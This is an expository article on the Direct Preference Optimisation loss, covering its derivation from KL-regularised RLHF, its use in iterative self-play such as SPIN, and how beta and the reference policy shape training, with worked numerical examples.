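# The Direct Preference Optimisation loss in iterative self-play: beta and the reference policy

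## What are preference training, a reference policy and self-play?

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better and the other as worse. DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen model, called the reference policy, and scales that comparison by a positive number, beta. The method was first used to learn from a fixed collection of human judgements. Researchers have since used its loss in self-play, where the model generates the worse response, or both responses, and training runs in repeated rounds. Beta and the reference policy have different effects in self-play, so settings that work in the original use may fail there.

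### Language models as policies

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws an end marker. The model therefore defines a probability for every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$.

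The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. Natural logarithms are measured in nats. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139 nats, or a probability near $10^{-60}$. A sensible answer can therefore be very improbable, and longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities because the sum has more terms. A log-probability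 means little on its own, so training methods mostly use the difference between two of them.

The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone collects prompts with good example responses, and training raises the model's log-probability of those responses. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect with the question "What is the capital of France?". A model fresh from training on web text might continue with more questions about capitals, whereas after SFT it answers that the capital is Paris. The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of the example responses. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that this loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the one the examples came from, which is called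 the target distribution.

SFT has an obvious gap. It gives the model examples to imitate and no examples of what to avoid.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, most people can tell which of two summaries is better, even if they couldn't write a better one.

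A pair records an order and nothing else. To turn many such orders into a score, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r$, and the probability that a rater picks response 1 over response 2 depends only on the gap between the rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

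The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the first response wins about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the gap between them. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and DPO later uses this fact.

The model cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, though groups of people can have such preferences. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well in practice.

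### KL divergence and the price of moving

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, whose recipe shaped ChatGPT. According to Lambert, OpenAI first ran SFT on roughly 10,000 examples. It then collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second network that scores a response to a prompt. Finally, it trained the language model on 31,000 prompts to produce high-scoring responses.

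The last stage is risky if high scores are the only aim. A reward model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons and is accurate only for similar text. With enough optimisation, the policy will drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates, or it may produce only a few high-scoring answers. The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a trusted starting point, with distance usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

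The building block of KL divergence is the log-ratio: the log-probability of a response under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the trained policy. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The log-ratio of A is $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$ nats and that of B is $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$ nats. Weighting each by how often the trained policy produces it gives

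$$0.9 \times 0.59 + 0.1 \times (-1.61) \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

Two identical policies have a divergence of zero, and any difference makes it positive. The value also depends on the order of the policies. Averaging over the reference policy's responses instead, and flipping the ratio, gives 0.51 nats for the two policies in the earlier example. In the version that RLHF uses, the penalty is largest when the trained policy puts a lot of probability on responses that were very unlikely under the reference policy.

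The goal of the final stage is then to make the average reward as high as possible after subtracting beta times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. Beta is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. In the example with two responses, let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average reward by 0.4 and the divergence by 0.37 nats, so the change improves the objective if beta is below about 1.09 and worsens it if beta is higher.

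The reference policy is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, which is also where training starts. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also allows the base model from before SFT, and Lambert mentions earlier checkpoints from the same training run. The KL penalty is optional. When the reward comes from checking answers to mathematics or coding problems, there is less for the policy to overfit, and Lambert lists several recent reasoning models whose developers dropped the penalty.

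### Why reinforcement learning came first

Neural networks are trained using gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Software computes these gradients and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. This is easy for SFT, where the example responses are fixed text. In the objective above, the policy generates the responses by sampling discrete tokens. A slight change to a parameter either leaves a sampled token the same or switches it to a different one, so the software can't compute a gradient of the reward by differentiating through the sampled text. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason researchers typically turned to reinforcement learning.

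Reinforcement learning avoids the obstacle by trial and error. The program samples responses, scores them, then raises the log-probability of those that did better than expected and lowers the log-probability of the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response, while each token receives a KL penalty equal to beta times its own log-ratio.

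Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works, but it is complex to run. The policy has to generate fresh text throughout training while the reference policy and the reward model run alongside it. Proximal Policy Optimization, the usual algorithm, adds another network to predict how well a response will score. Liu and colleagues list the amount of computing required and unstable training among the main limitations of RLHF.

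### Self-play

Self-play comes from games. Chen and colleagues trace it from Arthur Samuel's work in 1959 through the backgammon program TD-Gammon to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. A program trained this way always has an opponent of about its own strength, even as it improves.

For a language model the simplest version is a loop:

1. Sample a response to each prompt from the current model.
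2. Pair it with something better.
3. Train the model on the pairs.
4. Go back to the first step with the new model.

Each pass through the loop is called a round. The sampled responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. They are on-policy only at the start of a round, because training then changes the model from the version that produced them.

Some authors use "self-play" more broadly. *SPELL* (2025) describes self-play language models as ones that generate their own training data, their own reward signals or both, which includes systems where one model writes questions and then answers them. The DPO loss matters most for the narrower kind of self-play, in which a model learns in rounds from responses sampled from its current or earlier versions.

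The second step of the loop is the difficult one. The rules of Go determine who won, but no comparable rules determine which of two answers about, say, a medical symptom is better, so that judgement has to come from another source.

### Where the label comes from

Preference judgements originally came from human raters, who are expensive. Lambert estimates that one human judgement in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. Self-play raises the cost of human rating further because each round produces new responses that no one has rated.

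A judge or a checker can replace human raters. A judge is a language model that compares or scores responses, possibly the same model that is being trained. A checker is a program that, for instance, compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. A checker's verdicts are hard to dispute, but checkers cover few kinds of question, and one that looks only at the final answer will pass a correct result based on faulty reasoning. Judges can assess almost anything, but they have biases, such as favouring longer answers and text like their own output. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have more noise and little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Bias seems more worrying in a training loop, because random errors tend to average out while a consistent bias can push the model the same way in every round.

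The last option is provenance, meaning where the text came from. A response from the dataset counts as chosen and a response from the model counts as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset response notes a lack of current data and names buses as the traditional favourite. The model's response gives exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which Chen and colleagues suspect were made up. The label seems fair here, but the procedure does not check whether buses lead, and it would have produced the same label if the model's answer had been better.

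Provenance labels require no work beyond sampling the responses, and they are right on average as long as the dataset's responses are better than the model's. The better responses need not be human. Chen and colleagues write of human responses, but the dialogues in their experiments came from OpenAI's models. Developers also use provenance labels outside self-play. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, they took chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a related model with 0.6 billion.

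As the model's responses become more like those in the dataset, the preference label carries less information. In the limiting case that *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) considers, the two responses are identical, so there is no preference to learn from. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits what their method can achieve. A judge or checker doesn't impose this limit, because it can rank two responses that both come from the model.

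### DPO and SPIN

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023 to pursue the KL-regularised goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, using a loss on the log-ratios of the two responses. In 2024, Chen and colleagues introduced Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) to improve a model without collecting preference labels. They reused the SFT dataset for the chosen responses, took the rejected ones from the previous round's model, and trained with a loss that closely resembles DPO's.

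## How does the DPO loss work?

The DPO loss measures whether training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the KL-regularised objective of the previous section. They took the formula for the policy that maximises this objective under a given reward and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy. The resulting loss needs only four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy being trained and two from the reference policy.

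One pair will serve as an example throughout. Training starts from the reference policy, and after some training the log-probabilities are as follows:

| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −60 | −58 | +2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −53 | −3 |

### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose someone knew the reward of every possible response to a prompt. The objective is then the average, over the policy's own responses, of the reward minus beta times the log-ratio. Dividing by −beta turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

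$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move inside the other logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum fixes this. The sum is the partition function, $Z(x)$, and the division gives a proper policy, $\pi^*$:

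$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the reward and the reference policy but not on $\pi$, so only the KL divergence is left to minimise. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

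The formula multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the previous section's example, response A has a reward of 1, response B has a reward of 0, and each has a reference probability of 0.5. With beta set to 1, multiplying gives 1.359 for A and 0.5 for B. Their sum, $Z$, is 1.859, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B. The objective is 0.62 for this policy, compared with 0.5 for the unchanged reference policy and 0.53 for the policy that gives A a probability of 0.9.

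The formula is older than DPO. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, present it as a model from the study of human choice, in which the penalty can represent a person's limited capacity to process information. They also point out that computing the optimal policy exactly requires listing every option. A language model has too many possible responses to list. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{255}$ sequences of 50 tokens, and $Z(x)$ has a term for each of them.

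### From the policy back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing $Z(x)$ by using the formula in reverse. Let $h^*(y)$ be the log-ratio of response $y$ under the optimal policy, $\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The unknown sum is still there, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is beta times the difference between two log-ratios. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ is

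$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,h^*(y_w) - \beta\,h^*(y_l)\big)$$

Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset, with $h_\theta$ as the log-ratio under $\pi_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

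A response's implicit reward is beta times its log-ratio. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

With beta at 0.1, the chosen response in the worked pair has an implicit reward of 0.2 and the rejected one has −0.3. The margin is 0.5, so the model assigns the recorded label a probability of $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, and the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so for every pair both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

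The loss has fallen, but the policy still makes the rejected response about 150 times as likely as the chosen one, a gap of 5 nats in log probability. Under the reference policy, the rejected response was about 22,000 times as likely.

The cancellation makes DPO practical. Without it, the loss would contain the partition function $Z(x)$ for every prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating this sum takes a lot of computation. The cancellation works only when the responses share a prompt. If a rater compared answers to two different questions, their partition functions would not cancel. The partition function does cancel when a rater ranks more than two responses to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derive this version of the loss using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.

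### What the derivation assumes

The logistic function in the loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Zeng and colleagues show one way to justify it. If a rater perceives each response's reward with random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, then the probability that the rater prefers one response to the other is exactly the logistic function of the reward gap.

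The model also treats each label as a random draw from a preference probability. If many raters compare the pair in the worked example and 62.2% prefer the chosen response, the average loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 0.5. Most datasets have only one label per pair, though, and the loss for a single label keeps falling as the margin grows. Something else has to limit the margin, such as early stopping or other pairs that move the shared parameters in a different direction.

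The DPO loss can still have a single best policy when preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, with a finite set of responses, it has exactly one as long as every response has some chance of entering a comparison. This policy has no explicit formula in general, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives one for the special case where the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions. In that case, the best policy favours responses that appear more often as chosen than as rejected, and it may differ from the policy that RLHF would produce from the same comparisons.

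The comparisons also have to cover the responses that matter. Suppose a dataset compares A with B and C with D, but never compares a response from one pair with one from the other. The loss then determines the reward gap within each pair, but not whether A is better than C. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) guarantees that the policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows, under several conditions, one of which rules out this case.

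A response missing from the data gets no direct training signal, however good it is. Pan and colleagues prove a version of this in which a training step leaves the response's probability unchanged. But in a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on other responses will change its probability, though no term in the loss directly controls how.

Finally, the network has to be able to represent $\pi^*$. This is the assumption that recent theory has questioned most.

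Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation also assumes that the optimal policy gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. The algebra doesn't seem to use this assumption. Suppose the true reward gap in the worked pair is 0.5 and beta is 0.1. The formula for $\pi^*$ then adds $0.5/0.1 = 5$ nats to the log-probability gap under the reference policy, which was −10. The chosen response is therefore still 5 nats behind under the optimal policy, as in the example. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can also end with a policy that favours the rejected response, and they call this the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Their objection therefore seems to apply more to the objective and the choice of reference policy than to the step from RLHF to DPO.

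### Rewards that preferences cannot tell apart

Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing the reward with a log-ratio does not restrict which rewards DPO can learn, provided the policy can be any distribution.

They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

Rewards of 2 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 12 and 11, so both pairs predict the same preferences. Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies each term $\exp(r/\beta)$ by the same number, which cancels when we divide by $Z(x)$. We can't tell from comparisons which of the equivalent rewards is the true one, but we don't need to know this to find the optimal policy.

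Theorem 1 of the DPO paper is that every equivalence class contains a reward equal to beta times the log-ratio of some policy $\pi$, provided beta is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. To find it, take any reward in the class and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the example with responses A and B, $\log Z$ is 0.62, so rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.38 and −0.62. These are the log-ratios of the optimal policy, $\log(0.731/0.5)$ and $\log(0.269/0.5)$. Starting from rewards of 12 and 11 gives the same two numbers, because $\log Z$ is then 11.62.

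Each class contains only one such reward. If there were two, from policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, they would differ by some $f(x)$, so $\pi'$ would equal $\pi$ multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1 over all responses, so the multiplier must be 1 and the two rewards are the same.

This is the basis for the DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Any policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. That reward may still poorly reflect what people want if the data are misleading or training has gone badly.

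### The gradient

The loss is easier to understand through its gradient, which determines how each training step changes the policy. Writing $m$ for the margin,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the last bracket pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes act on the same parameters, however, so the chosen response sometimes becomes less likely instead.

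The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite label. In the worked pair, it started at 0.5 and has dropped to $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$. It would be 0.047 at a margin of 3, and 0.622 if training had gone the wrong way and produced a margin of −0.5. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by a small margin.

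Beta appears twice in the gradient, once as a factor in front and once inside the margin. With beta at 0.1, the total multiplier on the push is 0.05 at the start and 0.038 at the later point. The reference policy affects the gradient only through the weight, so it changes how hard a pair pushes the parameters and when the push fades, but not the directions of the push. In the worked pair, the push is already fading while the policy still favours the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction.

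When raters disagree about a pair, the two labels push in opposite directions. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_w$, the net push has weight $p - \sigma(m)$, the observed share minus the predicted share. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the chosen response in the worked pair. The model predicts 62.2%, so the net push favours the chosen response with a weight of 0.078, and it falls to zero when the prediction reaches 70%. Pan and colleagues prove a similar result for a response that appears in many comparisons. Its probability rises when it wins more often than the model predicts and falls when it wins less often.

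The weight is essential. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. A model trained this way to summarise Reddit posts produced long strings of the word "when". They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without a weight that shrinks, training can keep lowering a rejected response's probability long after the model has learned to avoid it, and damage the rest of the model's language.

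### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. The models were small even then, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the sentiment task, the GPT-2-large model had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO gained the most reward at every level of divergence. It even beat versions of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with access to the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so it seems that PPO did not optimise it well.

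The models also summarised Reddit posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned beta, which they set to 0.5 for this task and 0.1 by default elsewhere. When they tested both models on news articles without further training, the win rates against the reference summaries fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

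The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations released by Anthropic. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 judged better than the chosen responses in the dataset. It did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak because the public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than the base model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a stand-in for PPO.

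### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

Theorem 1 covers all possible policies, but a language model can represent only some of them. Even a model with billions of parameters has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so it cannot set each response's probability separately. If the model cannot represent the optimal policy, statisticians call it misspecified. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what the loss does in that case.

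They show that, with unlimited data, minimising the DPO loss is the same as solving

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{y,y'} \,\|\, p^{\theta}_{y,y'}\big)$$

Here $p^*_{y,y'}$ is the true probability that $y$ beats $y'$, $p^{\theta}_{y,y'}$ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts, and $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data. If the network can express the true reward, every term can reach zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise some error must remain, and the network will fit pairs with high counts better than pairs with low counts.

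Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising the probability of response 1 therefore always lowers that of response 2, the best one. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Raters tend to prefer response 1, and the only way to fit their preference is to increase $\theta$. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, fitting them means decreasing $\theta$. With beta at 2, the outcomes are roughly these:

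| | True reward | Before training | Mostly 1 against 3 | Mostly 1 against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 | 33% | 51% | 25% |
| Response 2 | 3 | 33% | 19% | 42% |
| Response 3 | 1 | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.09 |

When most comparisons involve responses 1 and 3, DPO makes the policy worse than before training. This happens even when the labels reflect the true preferences, the data are unlimited, the optimiser is perfect, and the reference policy covers every response, giving each a probability of one third. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid the mistake. It computes the average reward of the policy's own responses, which rises as $\theta$ falls, so it would correctly lower $\theta$ whichever comparisons were common.

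The example is tiny, and the general analysis relies on an approximation that is accurate only when beta is large and the policy stays close to the reference. The work proves that the failure is possible but does not estimate how often it affects real language models. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion through a different argument. When the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, training selects the policy that best fits the preferences, which may not be the one closest to the optimum.

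Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data its own adjustable number. This number is added to the implicit reward and can make up for whatever the network can't express. A penalty confines these numbers to changes that would not affect the RLHF solution. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The original model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with DPO scoring 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains fit the theory, but they don't establish that misspecification was the cause. The extra numbers might also help by compensating for mislabelled pairs, for example.

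RLHF has a weakness of its own, because its reward model can be misspecified too. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, judging both by the KL-regularised objective:

| What the models can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
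| Only the true reward | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| Only the optimal policy | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Neither | Either method can win |

Shi and colleagues suspect that the policy is usually harder to represent than the reward. A reward model assigns one number to a finished response. A policy produces the first token before the rest of the response exists, so the right probability for that token depends on the rewards of all possible continuations and on how likely the reference policy is to produce each one. For example, checking whether a finished proof is correct is simpler than knowing which opening line will lead to a correct proof.

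Experiments on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) tested the predictions using a dataset of safety preferences. When the first half of the policy's layers were frozen to limit what it could represent, RLHF with a perfect reward model did better than DPO. DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted. The experiments are small and the restrictions artificial, but both results match the theory.

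A complicated target also takes more data to learn. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a reward model can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, whereas DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, the two numerators are about 69 and 1,000. The reward model has this advantage only when it is trained with a method that searches for the few relevant features, and the guarantee is weaker for a method that needs less computation. In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 real preference pairs, an ordinary reward model still outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

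The fresh responses that self-play draws from the current policy are only a partial remedy. They change which comparisons count most in the fit but don't expand the set of policies the network can represent. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy alone is misspecified, DPO can remain worse than RLHF even with a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the RLHF objective. When the policy and the reward model have the same limitations, however, DPO on fresh responses can beat both RLHF and DPO on a fixed dataset.

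## What does beta control?

Beta appears in three places. In the KL-regularised objective, it weights the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the implicit reward, it converts preference odds into differences in log-probability. In the gradient, it scales the training steps. The derivation of DPO ignores step size because it describes only the best policy, but step size matters in training, and a very small beta can leave the policy close to the reference policy when the derivation predicts that it should move far away.

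Beta multiplies the log-ratio gap, $\Delta$, which is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The margin is therefore $\beta\Delta$. The previous section's worked pair has a gap of 5 nats.

### The price of KL divergence

The lower beta is, the further the optimal policy moves from the reference policy. For the earlier example, in which response A has a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, the optimal policies are as follows:

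| Beta | Probability of A | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.005 |

Doubling both beta and every reward would leave the optimal policy unchanged, because the policy depends on them only through the ratio $r/\beta$. A value of beta therefore means little until the rewards have a unit. In DPO, the Bradley–Terry model sets the unit so that a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the better response. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) makes this unit explicit with a noise scale $s$ for the raters, so that the preference probability is the logistic function of the reward difference divided by $s$. The beta in the DPO loss is then the KL penalty coefficient divided by $s$. Preference labels can't separate the two, so a beta of 0.1 could reflect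 a weak KL penalty or noisy raters.

One could instead limit the KL divergence and maximise reward within that limit. For each limit, some value of beta gives the same policy, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes beta in this way, as a Lagrange multiplier. The beta that matches a given limit depends on the rewards. With beta at 1, rewards of 1 and 0 lead to a divergence of 0.11 nats, whereas rewards of 5 and 0 lead to 0.65. A single beta therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference on some prompts than on others.

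During training, RLHF estimates the policy's divergence from the reference policy on the policy's own responses and penalises it directly. The DPO loss has no such term, so beta affects the divergence only through the log-probabilities of the responses in the preference pairs. Beta acts as the coefficient of a divergence penalty only if training reaches the minimum of the loss and the assumptions of the derivation hold.

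### From preference odds to log-probabilities

If a share $p$ of raters prefers the chosen response, the loss on that pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals $p$. This determines the ideal gap:

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logarithm is the log-odds of the preference, and beta is the exchange rate between log-odds and nats of log-probability.

| Share preferring the chosen response | Log-odds | Ideal gap, beta 0.01 | Ideal gap, beta 0.1 | Ideal gap, beta 0.5 |
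|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 110 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 294 | 29 | 5.9 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 460 | 46 | 9.2 |

A preference of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. With beta at 0.5, the optimal policy makes the chosen response $3^2 = 9$ times as likely, relative to the rejected one, as it was under the reference policy. With beta at 0.1, the factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. With beta at 0.01, the log of this factor is about 110 nats, summed over the tokens in both responses. If each response has 300 tokens, an average change in log-probability of 0.18 nats per token, upwards in the chosen response and downwards in the rejected one, is enough.

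The formula also converts a gap into a predicted preference. For the same policy, the 5-nat gap in the worked pair gives a preference of 51% if beta is 0.01, 62% if it is 0.1 and 92% if it is 0.5. With a smaller beta, each nat implies a weaker preference, so the policy needs a larger gap to express the same preference.

This is also why loss values from runs with different betas are not comparable. For the same worked pair and policy, the loss is 0.67, 0.47 and 0.08 at those three betas.

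### Gradient size and saturation

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The gradient's coefficient is $\beta/2$ at the start of training, so dividing beta by ten makes the first gradient ten times smaller. The weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the margin $\beta\Delta$ reaches 2.2. This takes a gap $\Delta$ of 22 nats with beta at 0.1, but only 0.44 nats with beta at 5, where a slight change in the policy removes most of the pair's initial weight.

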